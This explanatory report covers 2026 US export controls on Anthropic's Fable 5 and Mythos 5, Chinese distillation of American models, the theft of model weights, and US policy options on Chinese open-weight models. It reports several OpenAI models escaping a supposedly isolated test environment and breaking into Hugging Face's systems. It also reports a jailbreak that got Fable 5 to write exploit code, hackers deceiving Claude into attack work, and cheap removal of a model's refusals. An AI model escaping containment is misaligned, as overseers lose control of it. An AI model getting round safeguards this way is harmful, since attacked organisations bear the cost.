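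Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told government officials about it, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). An official quoted in *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (Axios, 2026) said the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release and the company had refused. Another official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the problem, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026).

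On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use either model. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in California. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

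Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because an address or a credit card shows roughly where customers live but not their citizenship, and staff in several countries may use the same American firm's account.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's version of what Amazon found. The jailbreak got Fable 5 to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could write the code, including Kimi K2.7, which has open weights. If this is right, the order withheld from foreign hackers only what they could already download from a Chinese company.

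Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. The government also had reason to worry about more than a single flaw, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model. Only safeguards keep ordinary Fable users from hacking abilities that Anthropic itself considers too dangerous to sell freely, and someone had bypassed them within three days. But even a serious jailbreak doesn't explain why the order covered ordinary foreigners as well as foreign spies, or why it left out Americans, who can also be criminals.

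### Is an answer an export?

The department used an "is informed" letter, its usual way of telling a single company that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says that such letters are fairly common for chips and chipmaking equipment going to particular customers in China, but that none had been as broad as this one.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited two powers. One lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when a product might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking skills gave some factual basis for using the second power, but finds no precedent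 for applying it to every foreigner regardless of country.

A more basic objection was that nothing had left the country. The weights stayed in the data centre, and users abroad got only text. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department had issued opinions that letting someone use software over the internet is not an export if the provider does not hand over technology or source code. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access. This suggests that legislators did not think it already could, though they may instead have wanted to settle a doubtful point.

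Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if the company "releases" the technology to them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat a chatbot's replies as a release of the chatbot. The government could answer that a rival can collect enough replies to train a copy. But the regulations don't treat sharing a compiled program with a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. By the same logic, access to a model would not be an export merely because someone could use its replies to copy it.

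The law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggested another argument, that a single answer might be controlled technology. If a model explained how to build something on the control list, the user would certainly receive that explanation. This seems the government's best argument, but it would support requiring a licence only for particular kinds of answer, whereas Lutnick's letter covered entire models.

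No court has decided who was right. Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The government could therefore send the same letter again, and the recipient could make the same objections. When the department restricted China's use of rented data centres in November, it avoided the problem by requiring a licence to supply the chips, which are unquestionably goods.

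### Trusted partners

Lutnick first eased the controls on 26 June, when he allowed a list of "trusted partners", American organisations that run or protect critical infrastructure, to use Mythos 5 without a licence. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Fable 5 stayed blocked for a few more days although it had stronger safeguards, perhaps because officials could vet a list of organisations but not the general public.

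Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic reports that the classifier stops the technique discovered by Amazon more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day, 19 days after the letter.

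Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and computing power for tests. OpenAI went further, although it was not publicly known to have received any such letter. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of customers whose names it had shared with officials. *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026) describes this as letting the administration screen the model's users.

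In August the White House completed a voluntary framework for reviewing new models. It did not plan to publish the framework, which reportedly leaves out open-weight models, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. American officials thus gained considerable influence over who gets the best closed models first, without a new law or a court's approval. This influence depends on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the government, and it doesn't extend to Moonshot or Zhipu.

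### What the allies concluded

The leaders of the G7 countries met in France a few days after the shutdown. Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, objected to a measure that treated Europeans like everyone else, saying, "We are a trusted partner." *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the order arrived as Brussels was preparing to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure supplies of chips and minerals. The British member of parliament Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026).

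Many European politicians concluded that they needed their own models. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, warned of "digital colonization", Tom's Hardware reports. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that customers in allied countries had no contractual remedy. The European reaction was awkward for Washington, whose AI Action Plan of July 2025 aimed to get allies to build on American technology.

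Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that such orders drive foreign customers to Chinese open-weight models. Their main example is Zhipu, which released GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown and advertised that anyone could run it without asking permission. Zhipu can't have trained the model overnight, so the order affected at most the timing and the advertising. Statements from the week of the shutdown are also weak evidence of what governments and businesses will buy a year later. Still, a buyer comparing Claude with a slightly weaker open-weight model now has a good reason to want at least a backup copy of the weaker one, because nobody can switch it off.

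Graylin and Rosenwasser also claim that a ban on foreign nationals bars most engineers at American laboratories from their own models, because up to 70 percent of technical staff were born abroad. This is exaggerated, because naturalised citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign persons. But Anthropic did have to exclude some of the people who knew the models best while trying to repair the safeguards.

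The order made less difference to China than to the allies, because Anthropic already refused to serve Chinese companies. But that refusal had not stopped all Chinese use of Claude. In September 2025, Anthropic discovered a group, which it attributed to the Chinese state, using Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and that a few of the break-ins succeeded. The hackers had told Claude it was doing defensive security tests. Anthropic could at least see what they were doing and close their accounts.

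### How a model learns from another's answers

Chinese developers can also distil Claude. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, then all at Google, made distillation well known in 2015 as a way to transfer the ability of a large "teacher" model to a smaller, cheaper "student". Most developers do this with their own models, which is legal. The dispute is about using a competitor's model as the teacher, which the big American companies forbid in their terms.

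A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. Call the teacher's probability for token *i* p<sub>i</sub> and the student's q<sub>i</sub>. The training program adjusts the student's weights to reduce this quantity:

L = −Σ p<sub>i</sub> log q<sub>i</sub>

L is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Someone with the teacher's weights can obtain all the teacher's probabilities and compute L directly.

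A customer of a closed model usually sees only the token that the teacher picked, and trains the student to make that token more likely. This reduces −log q<sub>i</sub> for one token at a time. Because the teacher picks token *i* with probability p<sub>i</sub>, the average over many answers is still L. Ordinary text is therefore enough to distil a model, but it takes more examples. If the teacher assigns two words probabilities of 90 and 10 percent, its owner can see this at once, while a customer would have to ask the same question dozens of times to estimate it.

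Developers mostly want good worked solutions, so they don't need to copy the probabilities that exactly. Worked solutions are much cheaper to buy than to discover, because the teacher's developer had to find out which data and training methods produce a skill, and most such experiments fail. The student's developer pays only for the successful result.

DeepSeek measured the advantage in 2025, using its own R1 model as the teacher. It trained one copy of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. This copy solved 47 percent of the problems on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils. Another copy, which learned from about 800,000 examples produced mostly with R1, solved 73 percent. Also that year, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere almost doubled a similar Qwen model's AIME score by training it on 1,000 solutions from a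 Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100s.

The thousand solutions mainly taught Qwen to use what it already knew in long, careful chains of reasoning. They were too few to teach it mathematics from nothing, but Alibaba had already trained it on trillions of tokens. In 2023, researchers at Berkeley trained weaker models on ChatGPT's answers. The models sounded so much like ChatGPT that they impressed human raters, but they hardly improved on tests of skills that the examples didn't cover. The researchers concluded that a better underlying model would help more than further imitation.

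Distillation therefore works best for a developer that already has a strong model, and training one takes chips. It doesn't reveal the teacher model's design or training methods, or transfer skills that the teacher refuses to demonstrate. Closed developers also tend to show customers only a summary of their models' reasoning. A student model that only imitates will usually remain weaker than its teacher, but its developer can improve it with more training, and can even pay to have the closed model grade the student's attempts.

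### Sixteen million exchanges

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had distilled its models. Anthropic made the most detailed accusation in February 2026, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to carry out more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The table shows what these exchanges would amount to if each answer were 5,000 tokens long and cost $15 per million tokens, the price of a mid-range Claude model. The real answers may have been much shorter or longer.

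| Developer | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Tokens | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | 0.75 billion | $11,000 |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | 17 billion | $255,000 |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | 65 billion | $975,000 |

On these assumptions the three companies would have spent about $1.2 million in total, which is very little for their size. The answers would amount to only about half a percent of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek trained V3. They could still matter, since far smaller sets of examples have had large effects. Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote *The ATOM Report*, thought DeepSeek's share too small to have done much for its next large model, but the numbers for Moonshot and MiniMax are harder to dismiss.

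The accused developers have denied part of this. In a paper in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers said that R1 had not learned its reasoning by copying OpenAI's models. They conceded that R1's base model was trained on web pages containing many answers written by OpenAI's models, so it may have learned from them indirectly. This would explain why DeepSeek's models sometimes introduced themselves as ChatGPT, which people often cite as proof of deliberate copying. Moonshot denies having built Kimi K3 by distillation. Outsiders can't see Anthropic's records, so they can't check how it traced the accounts to the three companies.

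*Dependence Day?*, a paper on the website of France's advisory council on AI, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, says that distillation "almost certainly" allowed Chinese laboratories to close much of the gap. To measure the effect properly, a developer would have to train the same model twice, once with answers from American models and once without, and publish both results, but the Chinese companies have no reason to do this.

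Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on a third of Moonshot's benchmarks, which is some indirect evidence that it did not merely imitate American models. Moonshot can have made very little use of Fable 5 in training Kimi K3. Before Kimi K3's release, Fable 5 was on sale only for three days in June and about two weeks in July, when most of the training must already have been over. Moonshot could have used older Claude models, though. Kimi K3's weakness at hacking is consistent with that but doesn't prove it.

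Distillation most likely saves Chinese developers months of work on particular skills, such as programming and using software tools, but probably doesn't account for most of their models' ability. If so, stopping it would put them further behind, perhaps noticeably, but wouldn't prevent them from reaching the frontier. Developers who rely on distillation also can't start copying a new model until it is on sale.

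### Making copying harder

American developers tightened their defences against distillation in 2026. They check more carefully who opens an account, look for groups of accounts that behave alike, and share signs of distillation with one another. According to the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, Fable 5 slowed itself down when it detected repeated attempts to build a student model. Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and these records could help it recognise distillation too.

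Buying answers for training is hard to detect because it looks much like ordinary business. Sixteen million exchanges spread over 24,000 accounts come to fewer than 700 per account, which a busy programmer could reach without any wrongdoing. A bank comparing models may send 100,000 similar questions in a day. A developer loses paying customers if it blocks accounts too eagerly, but by the time it is certain, it has already delivered the answers. Legal penalties, which American officials have also considered, would have to reach companies in China or the middlemen who supply them.

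Keeping a model off the market would prevent distillation altogether. Anthropic partly does this with Mythos 5 by restricting it to vetted organisations. But developers need income from their best models to pay for the next ones, so most can't hold them back for long.

### Stealing the weights

A rival that stole a model's weights would get everything that distillation leaves out. In 2024 the American research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which defines five levels of security by the attackers each should stop.

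| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and dishonest employees |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

RAND's researchers thought that no company could yet reach the fifth level, and getting there would take years and the help of national security agencies. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminals and most other attackers, but said it was not aiming to stop state hackers who specifically targeted the company. Those attackers matter most here, because a government that wanted to break an American monopoly could assign its best hackers to the job.

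No one has publicly shown that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights, but a careful thief would leave little evidence. Insiders have taken other secrets. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing documents about the company's AI chips and data centres for the benefit of China. Ding copied them into the note-taking program on his work laptop, converted them to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account.

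Weights are most exposed when a developer lets partners hold a copy. In January 2024 a model belonging to the French company Mistral appeared online, and the company's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked it. AI also makes theft easier. In July 2026 several OpenAI models broke out of a test environment the company had believed was isolated, found an unknown software flaw and got into Hugging Face's systems, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount.

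A state that stole Mythos 5 could remove the model's remaining safeguards and run it on its own chips, and no order from Washington could switch it off. The state would have only that version, and would have to break in again to get the next one.

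## What has the United States considered doing about Chinese models?

American companies can legally use Chinese AI models, and many do. By December 2026 the federal government had acted mainly against one developer, DeepSeek, whose products it had banned from its own computers. Officials and members of Congress have discussed much broader measures, but most of these would reduce American use of Chinese models without making Chinese developers less capable.

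### How Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor use Chinese models

In April 2026, two House committees began investigating American companies' use of Chinese models. A week earlier, the White House had accused China of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns*. The committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published their joint report on 20 November.

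They looked closely at three companies. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One model handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises some 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The food delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

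Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its coding tool Cursor, on a model from Moonshot AI. The public found out only when an independent developer recognised the underlying model.

The companies used Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customise and effective, according to the findings summarised in Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). The chairmen had already accepted these reasons in a July letter to DoorDash, quoted in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), and added that companies also want an alternative to a few closed providers. American developers offered little competition. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the best American open-weight model came tenth in the ranking the committees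 used, behind six Chinese ones.

Airbnb and DoorDash had no contracts with Chinese developers and had paid them nothing, so spending is a poor measure of how widely Americans use Chinese models.

The chairmen accept that running a model in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China, but they worry more about the model itself. Researchers have found that some Chinese models write less secure code when a request mentions a politically sensitive topic. This could matter for a programming tool, though it hardly matters for a customer-service chatbot. Anysphere trained its model further, which may or may not have removed any such fault.

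The committees also found a Chinese military tender from July that required DeepSeek's model for a cyber training centre. This shows that China's army finds the model useful, but it is weak evidence that the model endangers American companies that use it.

### Is this another Huawei?

The chairmen argue for acting early largely by citing Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned against the two companies' network equipment in 2012. Congress later gave rural carriers $1.9 billion to replace it, then added about $3 billion in December 2024. The chairmen fear that removing Chinese AI later would also take years and cost taxpayers billions.

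DoorDash's answers suggest that replacing a model would usually be much easier than replacing telecom equipment. A carrier had to buy new radios and send crews up towers while keeping its customers' phones working, whereas a company that runs an open-weight model can often load a different one onto the same chips. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one model, which was part of a larger system, could take up to six months, but that it could stop using most of the others almost immediately.

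If a hard case takes five engineers six months, at about $167,000 a year each, it would cost a little over $400,000. It would take about 12,000 such cases to reach $5 billion. There may be that many one day, but unlike small rural carriers, large companies could pay for their own replacements.

Models are harder to trace than network equipment, as the chairmen point out. A radio stays on its tower with its maker's name on it, while a company can rename a model and build it into a product, as Anysphere did. But companies often replace their AI models within a year, whereas network equipment lasts a decade or more. If better American models were available at the same price, much of the Chinese AI in American products would disappear without anyone having to find it.

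Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software, is a closer precedent in some ways. The Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to remove its products in 2017, and the Commerce Department banned sales to all Americans in 2024. Antivirus software needs deep access to a computer and constant updates from its maker, so Kaspersky could have used an update to attack its customers, and the software quickly lost its value once the ban stopped the updates. A downloaded model needs no connection to its developer. The developer therefore can't use an update to attack users, but cutting off the developer would also leave the model working as before.

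The comparison with Huawei is strongest on price. Rural carriers bought Chinese equipment because they couldn't find anything as good for the money, and companies that want to run their own AI are now in a similar position. A warning is unlikely to change their minds unless they have a comparable alternative.

### What Chinese developers would lose

Chips, training data and answers from closed American models all help Chinese developers build better models. American users help them much less. If Airbnb and DoorDash stopped using Chinese models, the developers would lose some publicity, some feedback and perhaps future licence fees, but no current income from either company. Chinese developers do earn money when they host the models for American users, and some of the measures below would reduce those sales.

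| Measure | Status in late 2026 | What Chinese developers would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on use | No general ban | American users |
| Entity List | Includes Zhipu; no listings over distillation by mid-October | American goods and technology, and so some capability |
| Bars on use by government and contractors | Order against DeepSeek in force; broader bill not passed by 19 October | American users |
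| Compulsory disclosure | Under discussion in November | Perhaps some American users |
| Government tests and warnings | Tests under way | Perhaps some users |
| Penalties for distillation | No comprehensive policy by mid-October | Training material, and so some capability, if penalties deter them |
| Joint rules with allies | Limited cooperation | Users or capability, depending on the rules |
| Support for American open-weight models | Bill advanced in September | Users in America and elsewhere |

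### A ban on use

Kimi K3's release in July revived the idea of banning Chinese models. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites an Axios report that parts of the administration had already tried to introduce de facto bans. Critics object that a ban would be almost impossible to enforce, would stifle innovation and would encourage monopolies, according to *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026).

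Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, also told CNBC that a ban was impossible and might raise free-speech problems, as Slashdot's *Lawmakers Probe Growing Use of Chinese AI Models In US Companies* reports. But large companies like Airbnb would probably obey a ban, even if individuals and criminals did not.

In one of the chairmen's examples, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October, reportedly using a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. An American ban would have made no difference unless the attacker had rented American servers.

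The Chinese experts in the Global Times article say that a ban would not stop China's progress. The newspaper has a strong incentive to publish that view, but the experts are probably right, because losing American users would not take away a Chinese laboratory's chips or researchers.

### What the Entity List does to users

In 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories to the Entity List. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), a news article based on Axios' reporting, describes this as a way to block American access to the laboratories' technology. That is misleading because the list restricts what people may send to a listed organisation, not what they may receive from it.

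An American company can download Zhipu's GLM-5.3, change it and sell products built on it. But because Zhipu is listed, the company needs a licence to send it hardware, software or unpublished technology that falls under American export rules. A programmer might therefore need a lawyer before sending unpublished code to Zhipu to help fix a fault in the model. Many large companies avoid dealing with listed firms, so a listing may discourage use of a firm's models without forbidding it.

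A listing can also reduce a developer's capability by cutting it off from American suppliers. But the chip controls already keep the most useful American hardware from every Chinese company, so a listing adds less than it would have before 2022. In September 2026, 20 months after Zhipu's listing, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, identified the company's newest model as the open-weight model most capable of hacking.

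Rumours of new listings over distillation circulated in late summer 2026. The government had made no such listings by mid-October, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

### Government computers and contractors

Governments can most easily control what they buy themselves. Texas, New York and Virginia restricted DeepSeek on state devices in early 2025, and lawmakers in Georgia and Kansas proposed bans that also covered other Chinese models, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). That April, the House Select Committee on China suggested barring federal agencies and contractors from buying Chinese models, as Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China’s DeepSeek AI Is a ‘Profound Threat’* reported. In December 2025, Congress restricted DeepSeek on intelligence agencies'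 national security systems.

On 24 July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they had. The department did not publish the order until October, according to *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (Nagle, 2026). It used a 2018 law that, as Mayer Brown (2025) explains, grew out of the Kaspersky case.

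Most of the dangers the department cites come from DeepSeek's app and its servers in China, which could expose officials' questions to the Chinese state. An agency could avoid these dangers by running the model on its own computers. But the department also warns that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", and the order covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's technology. Agencies had 60 days to request exceptions, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). A spokesperson for China's foreign ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security.

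Moolenaar's No Adversarial AI Act would extend the ban in federal systems to all models from countries the United States treats as adversaries. Congress had not passed it by 19 October, when the House Select Committee on China issued its statement *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The November report goes further and recommends barring Chinese models from federal contract work, with a narrow waiver process, and from high-risk parts of critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

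The bar on contract work could affect much of the economy, because the government spends more than $700 billion a year on contracts. A contractor might stop using Chinese models altogether instead of keeping separate software for federal work. It would first have to know what the rule covered, though. An earlier order under the 2018 law, against the Swiss software company Acronis, shows why that is difficult. PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins* explains that contractors may not supply an excluded company's products or use them in carrying out an affected contract. But the National Law Review points out that the rule doesn't define "use".

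If a ban covered Moonshot, a contractor might violate it by delivering a program partly written with Cursor's Composer 2, even if the finished program contained no AI.

### Disclosure, tests and warnings

In November the administration was considering a milder measure. Reuters reported in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the White House science office had discussed requiring companies that use Chinese AI, such as Airbnb, to say so on their websites. Officials hoped to discourage the use of Chinese AI without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support within the administration.

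Customers may not care enough for shaming to work. After the origin of Cursor's model became public, SpaceX still planned to buy Cursor's maker, Anysphere, for $60 billion.

The House chairmen want disclosure for another purpose, to help users find models with known flaws. Their proposed "AI bill of materials" would list the models behind a product, so a hospital, for example, could check whether its software contained a flawed one. This would be useful whatever country the model came from. But each company could list only what its suppliers had revealed, so a single dishonest supplier could hide a model from everyone further down the supply chain.

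A government can also test the models and publish what it finds. *Red Lines* (2026), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes that the Commerce Department assess each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. It also calls for federal cybersecurity alerts and guidance for cloud companies that host such models. When CNAS published the paper in June, the department had produced only three assessments of Chinese models, all weeks or months late. The department was faster in July, when it and its British counterpart reported on Kimi K3's hacking skills within about a week.

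Such tests can give buyers a concrete reason for caution. In 2025, for instance, the department found that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions. This matters more to a company whose agent reads strangers' emails, one of which might contain instructions to send out its customer records, than to a company that uses the same model to sort restaurant menus.

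CNAS argues that testers should assess what Chinese models can do, as well as how far they trail American ones. This makes sense for hacking, because a model that can break into a power company is dangerous even if an American model is better. But warnings can't stop attackers from using the model. According to the committees, spending $4,400 was enough to reduce the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent. Criminals can also learn which model to download from an official announcement that it is the best open-weight model for hacking.

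### Penalties for distillation

Penalties for distillation would target how Chinese developers build their models. On 22 July the director of the White House science office said Moonshot might have run a covert platform to distil American models on a large scale. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

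The House chairmen want to penalize the companies responsible, but by mid-October the administration had no comprehensive policy on distillation, according to Zhou. Legal action is difficult, partly because American copyright law generally does not protect text written entirely by AI. A developer whose model has been copied may therefore have to rely on its terms of service or on laws against fraud and hacking, which are hard to enforce against a company in Beijing. The government could instead use the Entity List, which requires no trial, but Zhipu's progress since it was listed suggests that listing might not deter companies much.

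For now, American developers are relying mainly on technical defences. Zhou reports that in October Anthropic stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation with Claude, a technique that had helped distillers extract its reasoning. The company also made it harder to use older models to get at newer ones. Such defences apply to every customer, so Anthropic doesn't have to prove who is behind an account.

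The committees also draw attention to a less publicised legal trade, citing a Forbes report that American firms earn about $500 million a year by selling labelled training data to Chinese laboratories. Labelled data can include expert solutions to hard problems or people's judgements of which answer is better. If the figure is right, a year of these sales is worth about 400 times the roughly $1.2 million that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's complaint might have cost.

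Price is a poor guide to how much either source improves a model. But the sellers are American companies whose contracts and invoices record the sales, so Washington could control this trade much more easily than it can catch distillers. The chairmen urge scrutiny of the sales. Chinese laboratories could hire experts elsewhere, including in China, but they presumably buy from American firms because those firms are better, cheaper or faster.

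### Getting the allies to join

A Chinese company that cannot buy an American model's answers directly might get them through a firm in an allied country. An American business facing a ban on Chinese models could rent one from a Canadian host. Joint rules with allies would close some of these routes. CNAS says cooperation so far has been limited and improvised, and it wants the State Department to hold monthly meetings with close allies. The House chairmen also favour working with allies.

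Sharing test results is fairly easy, as the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 shows, but agreeing on restrictions would be harder. Washington cut off allied governments' access to Claude in June, and Chinese open-weight models are among the few strong alternatives that it cannot cut off. Those governments would want some assurance about access to American models before giving up the Chinese ones.

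### An American alternative

Supporting American open-weight models is the only measure that would give Airbnb and DoorDash what they say they want. The House chairmen made it their first recommendation. A bill that advanced in Congress in early September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

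Hedlin proposes that the government promise to pay developers for open-weight models that meet set standards of performance and safety. The government would pay only on delivery, so taxpayers would bear less of the risk of failure. Hedlin thinks the promise would have to be worth tens of billions of dollars, several times the cost of removing Huawei's equipment. Federal agencies could also give preference to American open-weight models, and closed developers could sell other American companies the right to distil their models.

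Hedlin argues that American developers could make open-weight models safer too, by removing dangerous skills in ways that users cannot easily reverse. But foreign hackers could still choose a Chinese model without such precautions.

The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank in New York, has made a cheaper proposal. American developers want Congress to exempt them from antitrust law when they cooperate against security threats, because competitors who coordinate risk prosecution or lawsuits. The institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes granting this "safe harbour" only to developers that agree to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation.

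The institute thinks the schedule matters because American companies now release open models irregularly, so businesses cannot count on a successor to the model they use. It also expects low prices, because any cloud company could host the models, so hosts would have to compete.

It is less clear that the exemption is valuable enough to persuade developers to publish their weights. They already share some signs of distillation with one another, and a developer that gains little from further cooperation could keep its weights private. Publication would also make distillation easier, and Chinese developers could build on the American models directly. Support for American models could therefore take customers from Chinese developers while improving those developers' technology.

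The exchange's success would depend largely on timing. The best American open-weight model is about six months behind the closed frontier, so a closed developer that published its weights six months after launching each model would add little. To compete with Chinese models, it would have to publish after about three months. By then OpenAI or Anthropic would usually have a newer model to sell, so the lost income might be bearable. But a three-month-old frontier model may be good enough at hacking to fail the risk evaluation.

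## Will Chinese developers go on publishing their best models?

Chinese developers were still publishing their best models in December 2026, and the export controls that the Chinese government drafted in October would probably let them continue. But some developers have begun to attach conditions for large users, and the government could stop publication at any time. The developers might also run short of money. If Chinese releases ended, the models already published would within months fall too far behind to limit anyone's monopoly.

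### What a developer gains by giving a model away

Zhipu kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but switched to open publication after DeepSeek became famous by publishing R1. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, quote a Zhipu executive who said the company could not otherwise enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API". An API lets a customer's software use a model on the developer's servers.

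Publishing also suits a company that is short of chips, as Moonshot was when it paused new subscriptions in July. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) suggests that publishing the weights could spread the model far beyond Moonshot's own computers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May that China had only 5 percent of America's compute and was two years behind. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, having a twentieth of the compute means a delay of about 20 months, which is consistent with Liang's figure of two years. However, testers measure much shorter lags.

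Chinese chipmakers benefit too, because they can adapt their hardware to a published model without waiting for its developer. They need the help because, by Liang's account, it takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's.

In the paper for Congress's China commission, Luong describes a feedback loop in which wide use leads to better models, which are then used more widely. ByteDance, for example, turned one of Alibaba's Qwen models into a video-captioning model that became the most downloaded on Hugging Face in late 2025. But this feedback comes mostly from other developers. A company that runs Qwen on its own servers doesn't have to tell Alibaba how well it works. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert expects closed developers to pull ahead, partly because they can train on feedback from people who use their tools at work.

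The Chinese state has encouraged open AI development since 2017. It wants factories, hospitals and government offices to adopt AI widely, and free models make this cheaper. Luong describes a second feedback loop, in which factories that use small models produce data for improving them. American chip controls hardly affect this loop, because small models don't need the best chips.

Beijing also wants influence abroad. In July 2026, 29 countries joined a new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which promises developing countries access to AI. Cheung and Wang quote a Chinese law professor who expects countries that adopt Chinese models to accept Chinese technical standards too.

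The House chairmen see the releases as an attempt to make other countries dependent on China, as with Huawei's network equipment. An article in Lawfare similarly argues that free weights now give a supplier a way into a market, as subsidised telecom equipment once did. It cites Ethiopia, which needed years and a rival Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power over its own network. But Kimi K3 runs on Nvidia and AMD chips, so a country can use it without buying anything else from China. Its users depend on China mainly for the next version. The developers also have good commercial reasons to publish, so their releases are weak evidence of a plan to create dependence.

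### Stricter licences

Moonshot published Kimi K2 in 2025 with hardly any conditions. A company had to display the model's name if its product had more than 100 million monthly users or earned more than $20 million a month. Kimi K3 came under a custom licence with further conditions for large commercial users, and Moonshot now seeks a share of the revenue of other companies that host its model, according to Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*

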